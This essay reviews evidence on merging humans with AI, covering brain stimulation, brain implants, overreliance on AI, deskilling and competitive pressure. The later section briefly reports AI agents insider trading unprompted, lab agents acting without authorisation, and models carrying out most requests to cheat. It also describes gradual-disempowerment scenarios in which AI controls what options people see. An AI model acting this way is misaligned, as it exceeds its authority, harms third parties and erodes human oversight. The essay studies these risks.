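Citalopram may simply have made people more cautious. The review *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior* links serotonin to holding back when something unpleasant might follow, whether or not morals are involved. John Harris and Sarah Chan had already asked whether Jasper Schuringa would have tackled the airline bomber if a drug had made him averse to harming people. *Normal Human Variation* replied that the only evidence at the time came from imaginary dilemmas about harming innocent people, and that the other passengers had stayed in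 their seats out of fear, not because they thought it wrong to act. Crockett's later experiment used real money and real pain, but the stranger was again innocent, so it does not answer Harris and Chan's question.

No study has shown that any drug makes people reliably more moral. To show that, researchers would need to find that volunteers behaved better in many kinds of situation, over months or years, including towards people they disliked. Crockett and colleagues tested one dose and one kind of choice in a single session. Many patients take citalopram every day for depression, so researchers could at least study them to find out whether the effect lasts.

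### Deep brain stimulation and self-control

Electrodes inside the brain can have much stronger effects. More than 244,000 people have benefited from deep brain stimulation (DBS) since its first American approval in 1997, according to *Payers, Proof, and Public Trust* (Jha, Liu and colleagues, 2026). In Parkinson's disease, surgeons usually place the electrodes in the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain that helps people control movement and hold back actions.

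Doctors watch these patients for impulse-control disorders, such as compulsive gambling, shopping, eating or sexual behaviour. Scherrer, Smith and colleagues (2020) report in *Impulsivity and Compulsivity After Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson’s Disease* that the usual drugs for Parkinson's disease already make such problems two to three and a half times as likely. They combined 12 studies of patients before and after surgery. *Diagnostics and treatment of impulse control disorders, psychosis and delirium*, a German treatment guideline, describes a more recent study that followed patients from surgery onward. *Effects of STN and GPi Deep Brain Stimulation on Impulse Control Disorders* used old medical records and included patients with electrodes in a second brain region.

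| Source | Patients | Disorder before surgery | What happened to those patients | New cases after surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scherrer and colleagues | 582 | 162 | 86% improved | 38, mostly temporary |
| Study in the German guideline | 217 | 23 | 22 recovered fully | 8 |
| Review of medical records | 159 | 7 | 2 recovered | 17 |

In the first two sources, most patients who already had a disorder got better. Among those who had none before surgery, about 9%, 4% and 11% developed one. The true figures may be higher, because many clinics don't check carefully for new disorders. *Medications, Deep Brain Stimulation, and Other Factors Influencing Impulse Control Disorders* reports a survey in which 67% of Parkinson's centres had seen these after DBS, but only 13% consistently used a formal test for them.

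The improvement probably comes more from reduced medication than from the stimulation itself. DBS relieves the movement problems well enough for patients to take much less medication, 73% less on average by one estimate that Scherrer and colleagues cite. *Neuropsychological aspects of impulse control disorders in Parkinson’s disease* describes a study that compared DBS patients with patients who had no surgery. The study found no significant difference in the severity of their impulse problems after a year, and lower medication explained most of the early improvement.

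The current itself may affect self-control, depending on where it goes. In one experiment that Scherrer and colleagues describe, researchers recruited patients whose two electrodes sat at different depths and asked them to press a button at one signal and hold back at another. Patients failed to hold back more often when the current reached the lower part of the subthalamic nucleus, which has closer links to brain areas involved in thought. Other studies found no such effect, or found better control when the current stayed in the upper part.

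### Does the device change the person?

Philosophers have often written as if deep brain stimulation (DBS) were known to change patients' personalities. In *Deflating the “DBS causes personality changes” bubble*, Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen reviewed more than 1,535 articles for evidence of this. Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018) summarise the results in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*: only 12.5% of the first-hand studies offered significant evidence of a link, and the eight that investigated it had no control group. Without one, nobody can tell whether the stimulation changed patients directly or whether they changed because they were better. For example, someone who has depended on his wife for ten years and can suddenly go out alone may become restless or quarrelsome even if the stimulation has no direct effect on his character.

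Pugh and colleagues, who include Julian Savulescu, explain why even good trials may not show whether DBS changes a patient's character directly or through recovery. Doctors can compare the same patient with the current on and off. If the patient's character changes while the symptoms stay the same, recovery can't be the cause. But often both change together, and then either the stimulation or the recovery could be the cause. Researchers would need to compare these patients with others who had recovered just as much without stimulation. Such patients are hard to find, since doctors often use DBS only after other treatments have failed.

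In at least one patient, recovery was clearly not the cause. A 65-year-old woman with Parkinson's disease became severely but reversibly depressed when doctors sent current to a point 2 mm below the one that relieved her symptoms. This was a brief change of mood rather than a lasting change of personality, but it shows that a current can directly affect feelings.

Pugh and colleagues think the cause matters less than the change, because a patient who has become reckless has the same problem whether the current or recovery from illness caused it. That is reasonable for patients, but the cause matters a great deal when predicting what an implant would do to healthy people. They have no illness to recover from, so they would not experience changes due to recovery, but the current might well change them too.

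Merner, Frazier and colleagues (2024) report the most reassuring figures in *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation*. Before surgery, they asked Parkinson's patients to name the three personal characteristics they most feared losing. Each patient and a relative or other person close to them rated those characteristics before surgery and six and twelve months afterwards. At six months, four of the 49 patients who finished the study reported a substantial loss in at least one characteristic, and 23 reported a substantial gain. The relatives and friends gave similar answers. The ratings were not related to how much the patients' movement had improved, which is some evidence against the idea that better movement fully explains the changes.

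But the patients chose which characteristics to rate, so the study could have missed a change in one they didn't choose, such as caution. *Personality Changes after Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease* used standard questionnaires with 40 patients. Three months after surgery, relatives said the patients were acting with less forethought than before. Neither study had a control group. *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?* (Wilt, Merner and colleagues, 2021) lists the lack of randomised trials as a general weakness of this research.

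Patients may also want their personality to change. *Phenomenological Changes Associated with Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder* argues that such a change can be part of recovery for people with the disorder, who may be able to act on their own wishes once the intrusive thoughts fade. Doctors then have to judge which changes are improvements, and they can't rely on the patient's approval alone if the stimulation has affected what the patient approves of.

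### Three patients

*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation*, a 1986 case report by Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, describes a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in her right thalamus, which relays sensation to the cortex. The current, which she could adjust with a dial, gave her erotic sensations. According to a passage quoted in Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008), at worst she stimulated herself all day and neglected her family and hygiene. She developed an ulcer on the finger that turned the dial, and she tampered with the device to get a stronger current. At times she begged for someone to limit her access to it, then soon demanded it back. Portenoy and his colleagues concluded that people can become addicted to brain stimulation.

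Pleasure may not be the only reason for such behaviour. *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, an early report on two patients, describes how they also stimulated some regions at a high rate for other reasons.

In 2004 the Dutch psychiatrist Albert Leentjens and colleagues reported on a man in his sixties whose Parkinson's disease had improved greatly with deep brain stimulation. But the stimulation also made him manic, and he ran up serious debts. Medication did not control the mania. When his doctors turned the current down, he became calm but could hardly move. No setting relieved his Parkinson's without making him manic, so he had to choose between living in a nursing home, mentally well but bedridden, or in a psychiatric hospital, mobile but manic. His doctors switched the stimulation off before asking him and judged him competent to decide. He chose the hospital.

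Matthis Synofzik and colleagues (2012) described a German man who had deep brain stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder and severe anxiety. The electrodes reached the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system. As his doctors raised the voltage to find the best setting, he became happier, and at the highest voltage he felt ecstatic, almost too much so. They chose a lower voltage that controlled his symptoms. The next day he asked them to turn it up a little so he would feel happier, but the neurologist refused.

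Journals publish cases like these because they are unusual, so they are weak evidence of how often such things happen. They do show that an electric current can change what a person wants, and that the person may notice the change and still be unable or unwilling to resist it. Portenoy's patient knew that her behaviour was out of control, and Leentjens's patient chose the mania in advance.

They also raise the question of which version of the patient should decide. Pugh and colleagues point out that most drugs wear off, so a patient regularly gets a chance to judge the treatment with less of it in their system. DBS usually runs all the time, so a patient deciding whether to continue it may be doing so under its influence. Leentjens's team could avoid this by switching the device off. Researchers interviewed for *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation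 Trials* warned that some patients may not see that anything is wrong. People who had merged with an AI system might be unable to think clearly enough to judge it while it was paused.

### Implants that read the brain

Far fewer people have a brain-computer interface (BCI) than have DBS. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Xing, Zhang and Tu, 2026) cites a count of 67 people who received long-term implants in trials between 1998 and 2023. It also cites another review, which used broader criteria and found 214 patients. Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026) reports that Neuralink had worked with more than 30 participants by November 2026. Neuralink implanted nobody before 2024, so adding its participants to the 67 gives roughly 100 people, plus the recent patients of other groups.

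The American regulator has allowed Neuralink to start a pivotal trial, the kind a company uses to seek approval to sell its device. *Recent applications of neural interfaces in musculoskeletal disorders*, published in October 2026, lists Neuralink's competitor Synchron as preparing one. Another competitor, Paradromics, began recruiting for its first trial in 2025.

The implants have given some patients back important abilities. *Brain-computer interface*, a review for doctors, describes a man with paralysed arms and legs who could reach, grasp and feed himself after surgeons linked electrodes in his motor cortex to others that stimulated his arm muscles. Another patient walked on stairs and steep ramps with crutches.

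Speech implants have produced the highest speeds. They pick up activity in the parts of the motor cortex that control the mouth and throat while a patient tries to talk, and software works out the most likely words. In *A High-Performance Speech Neuroprosthesis*, Francis Willett and colleagues (2023) reported 62 words a minute from a woman with ALS, using a 125,000-word vocabulary, but about one word in four was wrong. Nicholas Card and colleagues (2024) later got 97.5% of words right with another ALS patient, who used the implant for conversation at about 32 words a minute, compared with around 150 in ordinary conversation.

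Most of the available figures for cursor speed come from Neuralink. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), a French compilation of the company's announcements, says an able-bodied person using a mouse averages 8 to 10 bits per second. Neuralink says that several participants have reached this range and that one exceeded it in his first week. Others typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements. These are the company's own figures and probably reflect its best users. Even so, they only bring a paralysed person up to about 10 bits per second, the rate at which Zheng and Meister think human thought proceeds.

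Scientists have also begun to decode inner speech, the words people say silently to themselves. In *Inner Speech in Motor Cortex and Implications for Speech Neuroprostheses* (2025), Erin Kunz and colleagues worked with four people who had electrodes in their motor cortex. When participants imagined saying sentences, the decoder correctly identified at best about three in four words, from a vocabulary of 125,000. It also picked up some words participants had not meant to share, such as numbers they were silently counting. To prevent this, the team tried a system that stayed locked until the user thought of an unusual password, which it recognised more than 98% of the time. Worries about such leaks have already led some lawmakers to protect neural data.

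Inner speech is a small part of thinking. A device that can decode a sentence someone is rehearsing in their head cannot yet read a half-formed plan or the reasons behind it. An AI system would need access to both to share a person's thinking rather than only transcribe their words.

### What devices write to the brain

Most BCIs only read brain activity, but a few also stimulate the cortex to produce simple sensations, such as a touch on a paralysed hand or a spot of light. Xing and colleagues describe five people who received stimulation for touch over two to ten years, with a total of more than 170 million electrical pulses. On 53 occasions, a sensation continued after the current stopped. Most of these sensations lasted under ten seconds, the longest lasted about nine and a half minutes, and none was painful. The participants needed slightly stronger currents to feel anything as time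 went on, but one could still feel touch through the implant after ten years.

These results suggest that supervised stimulation of the touch area is fairly safe. They provide little evidence about putting information from an AI system into someone's mind. No device can yet write a fact, an argument or a memory into a human brain. DBS can alter mood and drive, but it does so by sending the same simple pulses to a whole cluster of cells.

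### Complications and loss

The best long-term record comes from BrainGate, an American research programme whose electrodes connect through the skin to a plug on the skull. Xing and colleagues report 68 device-related complications among 14 participants over a total of 12,203 days with implants, or about two per person per year. Six were serious, or about one for every five and a half years of use. About half of all the complications were skin problems around the plug or the incision. No participant had a device-related infection inside the skull that led to a hospital stay, intravenous antibiotics or removal of the implant.

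Synchron's implant avoids open brain surgery because doctors pass it through a vein. After a year, four patients had no blocked vessels and only mild side effects, such as bruising. In Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, some of the implant's fine threads pulled back from the brain. The company says that it has since improved the signal in 18 of the next 20 participants, and that it has recorded no serious adverse effects related to the device.

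Electrodes also wear out. Researchers examined 980 electrodes removed from three people after two and a half to six years and found damage to the coatings, insulation and tips. Doctors can't see most of this damage while the implant is in use. Researchers have paid more attention to performance than to patients' health. Of the 112 studies in *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*, 69.6% measured how well software decoded the signals and 17.9% measured clinical outcomes.

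An implant can stop helping its user even when the hardware still works. A woman in Utrecht with ALS used her implant at home for almost seven years, and for more than three of those years it was the only way she could start a conversation. Her control of it became unreliable, although engineers found no technical fault, and she stopped using it seven and a half years after the operation.

Removing an implant can be distressing in a different way. Frederic Gilbert, who had warned against exaggerated claims about DBS, later worked with an Australian epilepsy patient named Rita Leggett. *How I Became Myself After Merging with a Computer*, which he published in 2023 with Marcello Ienca and Mark Cook, describes how an implant warned her of coming seizures and gave her the confidence to live normally. She came to feel it was part of her. When the company that made the device ran out of money,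 doctors removed it against her wishes, and she grieved for it years later.

Leggett's implant only gave warnings, and she remained fully able to think without it. If someone had relied for years on an AI system for memory and judgement, losing it could be much worse.

### From patients to healthy people

The good results in patients are hard to apply to healthy people. Parkinson's patients often regain control of their impulses after DBS because they can cut down on a drug that weakened it. A healthy person takes no such drug, so they would not get this benefit but would still face any direct effect of the current on self-control. But the new disorders that some patients develop may be partly due to their illness or their remaining medication, in which case healthy people would be at less risk.

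Similarly, an implant that restores speech shows that software can carry out intentions a person already has, but not that a brain can use abilities it never had. Bowman's volunteers are better evidence on that point because they were healthy. The drugs increased their drive but did not improve their solutions.

Small sample sizes are another limit. If researchers follow n people and see no case of some disaster, the risk per person could still reasonably be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n). At that risk, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no case.

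| People followed without a single case | Highest risk still plausible |
|---|---|
| 4 (blocked vessels with Synchron's implant, after a year) | 53% |
| 14 (serious infections inside the skull in BrainGate) | 19% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

Early trials can therefore rule out only common problems. The danger could be unacceptable even if only one merged person in a million became willing to cause a catastrophe. To rule out a higher rate than that, researchers would have to follow about three million people and find no cases. They would also need a way to recognise such a person before a catastrophe happened.

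Evidence that something can go wrong in patients applies more easily to healthy people. They have the same reward system as the man who asked for more happiness, and nobody has given a good reason to think that stimulating it with a current would not change what they want. We don't know how strongly they would react or how many would lose control.

Patients also have doctors who can refuse a request. In the German case, the neurologist kept control of the voltage, whereas Portenoy's patient controlled the dial herself. A company that sold mood or motivation as an upgrade would have a commercial reason to let customers control the dial.

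None of these studies tested how patients used power over other people. Researchers could learn something about this without implanting anyone new by asking DBS patients to play a money game like the one in Bendahan's experiments, once with the current on and once with it off. Some patients would be too unwell with the current off, and people might behave differently for larger stakes. But the game would measure how altering patients' brains affects the way they treat other people, which personality questionnaires can only estimate.

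## What happens when people rely on AI systems

Very few people have brain implants, but hundreds of millions already use AI systems to write, plan and make decisions. Relying on these systems is the weakest form of merger, because the person and the machine remain separate and the person can stop at any time. It is also the only form researchers have been able to observe on a large scale.

### Does the human still add anything?

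In 1997 the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. A year later Kasparov helped introduce a form of chess in which each player could consult a computer, and for some years a person with a computer could beat a computer alone. In 2005 two American amateurs using three ordinary computers won an online tournament against teams that included grandmasters. Kasparov credited their skill in directing the programs. But the programs kept improving, and today a player who overrules one usually makes the move worse. Human help improved the play only while the programs had weaknesses a person could spot, but people still cite the 2005 result as evidence that humans and machines do best together.

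Research on other tasks supports the same conclusion. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. On average, the teams did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever partner was better alone. The teams did 0.46 better than people alone when people were the stronger partner, but 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger.

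One group of researchers used the same set-up for several tasks, with an AI system that was right 73% of the time in each.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together | At least one right, if their mistakes are unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 88% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | 95% |

The last column, calculated from the first two, shows what a team could achieve if the person always knew when to trust the AI. The bird teams came close, but people judging hotel reviews would have done better to accept every AI prediction. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are bad at a task are also bad at judging when the AI is wrong. If so, people would be worst at supervising an AI system in the abilities where it most surpassed them, which are the ones they would hope to gain by merging.

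Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, using AI agents to find and read the studies. By late October 2026 the analysis covered 420 papers, nearly all of them new. Teams beat people alone by 0.53 and fell 0.35 short of the better partner. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues checked just 30 papers at each stage, so the agents may have made mistakes that nobody caught. Even so, the result was strikingly similar to the earlier one, despite coming from different studies of a different kind of AI.

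In the newer studies, teams did better when people and AI handled separate parts of the task, though those studies may also have differed in other ways. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the studies behind the 2024 result. Most of those studies did not tell participants how their decisions turned out, and the ones that did had somewhat better results. People may therefore be able to learn when to trust an AI system, but this will be hard when the results of a decision take years to appear or when only another AI system can check whether the answer was right.

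A person who makes a good AI system slightly less accurate may still be worth keeping involved if they would stop a bad one. To do that, they would have to notice that something was wrong.

### Do people notice when the AI is wrong?

People who use AI tend to think they did better than they did. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people used AI to solve 20 logic problems from the American law school entrance test. WBUR (2026) reports that AI users scored about three points higher than people without AI, but overestimated their scores by about four. According to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, the final version of the research had about 500 participants, who could earn extra money by judging their performance accurately. So the overestimates probably weren't due to carelessness.

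People also misjudge how much they use AI. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants said they would want AI help with 33% of a set of simple tasks, but when they had the option, people used it for 47%. The study found no evidence that it saved them time or effort.

The Wharton researchers Shaw and Nave tested what happens when the AI is wrong. They used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In one well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Some participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly programmed to give either the right answer or a confident wrong one (Wharton Executive Education, 2026). When the chatbot was wrong, people's accuracy fell to about 31%, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive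 surrender, study finds*. Having the chatbot also made people more confident, even when its advice was wrong. People who enjoyed thinking hard, or who were good at solving unfamiliar problems, rejected bad advice more often. This gives some support to those who want to improve human reasoning before people rely more heavily on AI.

The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes a later experiment with a model that usually got the questions wrong. Without AI, people answered 27% correctly and admitted they didn't know 44% of the time. With AI, those figures fell to 9% and 3%. Paying people for good answers raised them only to 16% and 8%.

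In both experiments the researchers made the AI give wrong answers often, so the results don't show that AI makes people less accurate in daily life, where its answers are usually better. But they suggest that a human check offers little protection. The Next Web reports that Shaw and Nave's participants accepted wrong answers about 80% of the time. Suppose an AI system makes a mistake in 1% of cases and its user accepts four out of five of those mistakes. The user's check reduces the error rate only to 0.8%, and the user may add new errors by rejecting good advice. A person who made a hundred times as many decisions would need a far larger improvement.

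Feedback might help people use AI assistants better. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that people hand less of their thinking to an AI assistant when feedback makes them monitor their own understanding.

### Do skills fade?

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that helps doctors detect them. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises a study of 1,443 examinations that 19 experienced doctors carried out without the system. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before the system was introduced, and in 22.4% in the three months after.

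The study couldn't show that AI caused the drop. The patients in the two periods differed somewhat, and the researchers adjusted for several differences but may have missed others. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), noted that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI was introduced. The extra work may have left the doctors tired or rushed. Osmani also questioned whether doctors with more than 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months.

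A Norwegian trial tested the idea more directly by following the same doctors before, during and after a period with AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 doctors and 5,013 colonoscopies. The doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 29.7% of examinations before they had AI and in 30.0% after it was removed.

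The six experienced doctors' detection rate went from 28.3% to 27.2%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Their odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times what they had been (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89), so the Norwegian doctors probably didn't decline that much, although both studies are consistent with a smaller decline. The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI, but showed no clear sign of having learned anything lasting from it. Three of those seven doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase, so the result for them is less certain.

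Relying on AI may harm people's skills more while they are still learning them. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles first without AI, then with the option of asking it for help, and finally without it again. They asked more often when help cost them less, and those who asked did worse in the final test, though some of them may have been slower learners anyway.

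The effect also seems to depend on how people use AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a programming contest site from 2018 to 2025. Signs of AI use were associated with slower progress among most users, but not among those linked to two elite competitions. A likely reason is that people who had let AI replace their practice couldn't qualify for competitions that tested their own skill.

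*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that, in experiments, AI has repeatedly improved people's performance while they have access to it but left their later unaided ability unchanged or lower. It does not treat this as proof that AI is eroding learning on a large scale.

### Do people behave worse when a machine acts for them?

In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues gave 597 people a chance to cheat. Each person rolled a die ten times in private and earned one cent for every point they reported. Honest reports would earn about 35 cents on average, while claiming ten sixes would earn 60.

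Some people reported the rolls themselves, while others had a machine do it. The researchers varied how people instructed the machine.

| How the rolls were reported | Share of people who were honest |
|---|---|
| The person reported them | 95% |
| The person told the machine what to report for each number | about 75% |
| The person chose example data to train the machine | about 50% |
| The person set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

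In a second experiment with 801 people, those assigned to a machine could choose whether to use it. About half did, and their honesty rates were almost the same as in the first experiment. Köbis and colleagues think people avoid cheating partly because they don't want to see themselves as dishonest. Someone who turns a dial towards profit never has to say "report a six when I roll a two". This is worrying for merging, because a slow human who only steers a fast machine would mostly give it goals of this general kind.

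When people wrote their instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, and they asked human helpers about as often as AI models. Human helpers carried out roughly 25 to 40% of the requests for complete dishonesty, even though refusing lost them money. AI models carried out about 95% in the die game. In another experiment, people could hide income from a tax that went to the Red Cross, and the models carried out about 60% of the requests to declare nothing. The best way to stop the models was to add a firm ban on the specific form of cheating to the user's instructions, but someone would have to think of each form in advance.

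The stakes were tiny and the models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, so these rates may not apply to current systems. But human helpers blocked more than half of the worst requests, and replacing such helpers with obedient machines removes that check.

AI systems may also do harm that their users never asked for. Köbis and colleagues mention ride-sharing software that was set to maximise profit and urged drivers to move elsewhere so that fares would surge. They also cite research in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, began insider trading without being told to while pursuing profit. In 2026 several laboratories reported that their agents had done things they were not authorised to do, and CBS News' *Experts discuss the potential dangers of AI* links growing concern about AI safety partly to reports of models "going rogue". These reports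 don't show how often this happens in ordinary use, but they suggest that a merger could join a person to a system that no one reliably controls.

### Giving up control one decision at a time

People could lose control of their future even if no AI system ever broke a rule. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue roughly as follows:

1. AI will become a more competitive alternative to people in almost every role, including work, government, art and companionship.
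2. Decision-makers will therefore come under pressure to replace people, and those who resist will lose out to those who don't.
3. Economies, states and cultures have served human interests because they needed people to take part. Once they no longer need people, they will have less reason to serve them.
4. Companies that profit from replacing people will use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which will make the change harder to reverse.
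5. People may therefore lose most of their influence without anyone having planned it.

CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* describes a hypothetical hammer factory whose owner can buy robots that make hammers faster and AI agents that run the office. The owner may be fond of the staff, but a rival that replaces its own staff can sell hammers for less. Similarly, a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would depend much less on its citizens' work and would have less reason to care what they wanted.

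The same pressure would apply inside a merged person. Someone who paused to let their human half think would lose business to someone who let the machine half decide. This is the bottleneck objection with competition added.

Benjamin Boudreaux, a researcher at the think tank RAND, has studied how this might happen in particular decisions. He explains in Homeland Security News Wire's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* that AI might take people out of a decision, become one of the parties making it, or control which options people see. He considers the third the most subtle, because people don't notice that an option is missing if they never knew about it. They would still make every final choice, and might feel relieved that decisions had become easier. Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how wide a range of decisions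 AI handles.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume steady technological progress, which a war, a serious accident or new laws could interrupt. This is a good reason to distrust any timetable, but if AI still ended up better than people at nearly everything, a pause would only delay the outcome.

Another objection is that new technology has usually made people better off. Kulveit and colleagues answer that people benefited because the economy still needed them. But most rich countries also spend heavily on pensioners and small children, who do little paid work. A defender of their argument can reply that pensioners vote and children have parents who work, so neither group shows what would happen if nobody's work mattered. The objection still has some force, since people also support the old and the young because they care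 about them, and they wouldn't stop caring just because a machine could do their jobs.

People might also stay in charge by owning the machines, much as shareholders own companies they couldn't run. Whether this would work depends on who enforced their property rights. In Future of Life Institute's *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover*, David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, discusses how those rights could erode. If AI systems ran the courts and the police, an owner might have a legal claim but no way to enforce it. An AI system that was loyal to its user could help by warning them early and defending their claim. The argument that owners could lose control is therefore weaker if alignment succeeds, though companies and states would still compete.

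People also don't hand over everything they can. After trying both doing a task and delegating it, 74% of the participants in Köbis and colleagues' later experiments said they would rather do it themselves in future. But people's stated preferences may be a poor guide to what they do, since the participants in *The efficiency-gain illusion* used AI more than people had said they would want to.

### What an implant would change

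An implant would make it almost effortless to ask an AI system for help. The logic puzzle experiment suggests that people would then ask more often, and so get less practice thinking for themselves. That would matter most to someone who lost the implant, as Rita Leggett did.

People would probably become worse at noticing the machine's mistakes. A chatbot's answer appears on a screen, so the user knows where it came from. If the answer felt like the user's own idea, as Musk hopes it would, they would have no reason to check it. On the other hand, an implant might detect when the user was unsure and let the AI take over only then. That would work if people felt unsure when they were wrong, but the experiments on overconfidence suggest they often don't.

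Merging with a machine might or might not make it easier to cheat. If the machine acted on half-formed wishes, users would never have to state a dishonest request, and might cheat as freely as the people who turned the dial. But if they experienced the machine's acts as their own, they might feel as guilty as if they had cheated in person. Researchers could test this without surgery by varying how closely people identify with the machine that reports their rolls.

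A faster connection between a person and an AI wouldn't change which requests the AI would carry out or refuse, since that depends on how its developers trained it and what safeguards they added. It wouldn't reduce the pressure from competitors either. If the AI was already better at a task, the person would still have to know when not to intervene.

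## Who would get the power: competition, public opinion and law

Pressure from competitors could also push people to merge. They might give in, as Phoenix expects, even if nearly all of them would have preferred that nobody merge.

### A race that nobody wants

A game with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Ana and Ben are translators who compete for the same clients, and each can get an implant that speeds up their work. If neither gets one, both score 0. If only one does, that person takes most of the clients and scores 2, while the other scores −3. If both do, they share the clients as before but have paid for surgery and accepted its risks, so each scores −1.

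| | Ben stays as he is | Ben gets the implant |
|---|---|---|
| Ana stays as she is | Ana 0, Ben 0 | Ana −3, Ben 2 |
| Ana gets the implant | Ana 2, Ben −3 | Ana −1, Ben −1 |

If Ben doesn't get an implant, Ana does better with one (2 instead of 0). If he gets one, she still does better with one (−1 instead of −3). Ben can reason the same way, so both get implants and end up with −1, although both could have had 0 without them.

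The result changes if the implant is good in itself. Ana might enjoy a better memory even if everyone else had one too. Let b be the value of such benefits, which we add to the score of anyone who has the implant. If both people have it, each scores b − 1, which is better than 0 only if b is more than 1. But Ana gains b + 2 by getting the implant whatever Ben does, so she will want it whenever b is above −2.

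| Value of the implant in itself (b) | Do both get it? | Score for each |
|---|---|---|
| −1.5 (it harms them) | Yes | −2.5 |
| 0 | Yes | −1 |
| 0.5 | Yes | −0.5 |
| 2 | Yes | 1 |

People in this game buy the implant in all four cases, but it leaves them better off in only one. Strong sales would therefore be poor evidence that merging was good for the people who did it.

Ana and Ben could agree to stay as they are, but whether the agreement lasted would depend on how quickly each could catch the other cheating. Suppose that b is 0, that they play once a year, and that Ana secretly gets an implant. She scores 2 a year until Ben finds out and gets his own, and −1 a year after that. If he finds out after one year, she has gained 2 points and will lose them over the next two years. If he takes five years, she has gained 10 points and will need ten more years to lose them. A brain scan would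 reveal an implant with metal parts, but it is much harder to tell how much someone relies on an AI system through an ordinary phone.

A law could also change the scores, since a penalty larger than b + 2 for getting an implant would make it better to go without one. Real people are less predictable than Ana and Ben, and some would never accept an implant. Many jobs also don't reward speed this strongly.

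### What people say they want

The best-known survey on the subject predates ChatGPT and Neuralink's first patient. In November 2021, the Pew Research Center asked 10,260 American adults about brain chips that would let people "far more quickly and accurately process information". According to its report *AI and Human Enhancement* (2022), 78% would not want one and 20% would. Asked about widespread use, 56% called it a bad idea for society and 13% a good one. Only 24% thought the chips would improve people's judgement and decisions, while 31% thought the chips would make these worse.

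Sixty per cent expected most people to feel pressure to get a chip if chips became common. Together with the 78% who did not want one, this looks a lot like the game, although respondents were predicting how others would feel and may have been wrong.

Americans were much more positive about treatment than about enhancement. In the same survey, 77% favoured implants to help paralysed people move and 64% favoured them for mental decline in old age. Only 25% favoured implants that would let people search the internet by thought, and 42% opposed them. Most respondents (59%) said enhancement would be more acceptable if users could turn its effects on and off.

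An earlier survey, Pew Research Center's *U.S. Public Wary of Biomedical Technologies to ‘Enhance’ Human Abilities* (2016), found that 66% would not want a brain chip. The rise to 78% may not mean that opposition grew, because the two surveys described the chip differently.

Later surveys in other countries found a similar gap between treatment and enhancement. El-Osta, Al Ammouri and colleagues (2025), in *Community perspectives regarding brain-computer interfaces*, asked 806 British adults which kind of BCI they would consider using for various purposes. Of these, 632 would consider an implant for complete paralysis, but only 103 would consider one to improve their memory or attention. Another 390 answers favoured a device worn outside the head for improving memory or attention. The sample was not representative, since two thirds had a degree. Of those surveyed, 65% had never heard of BCIs.

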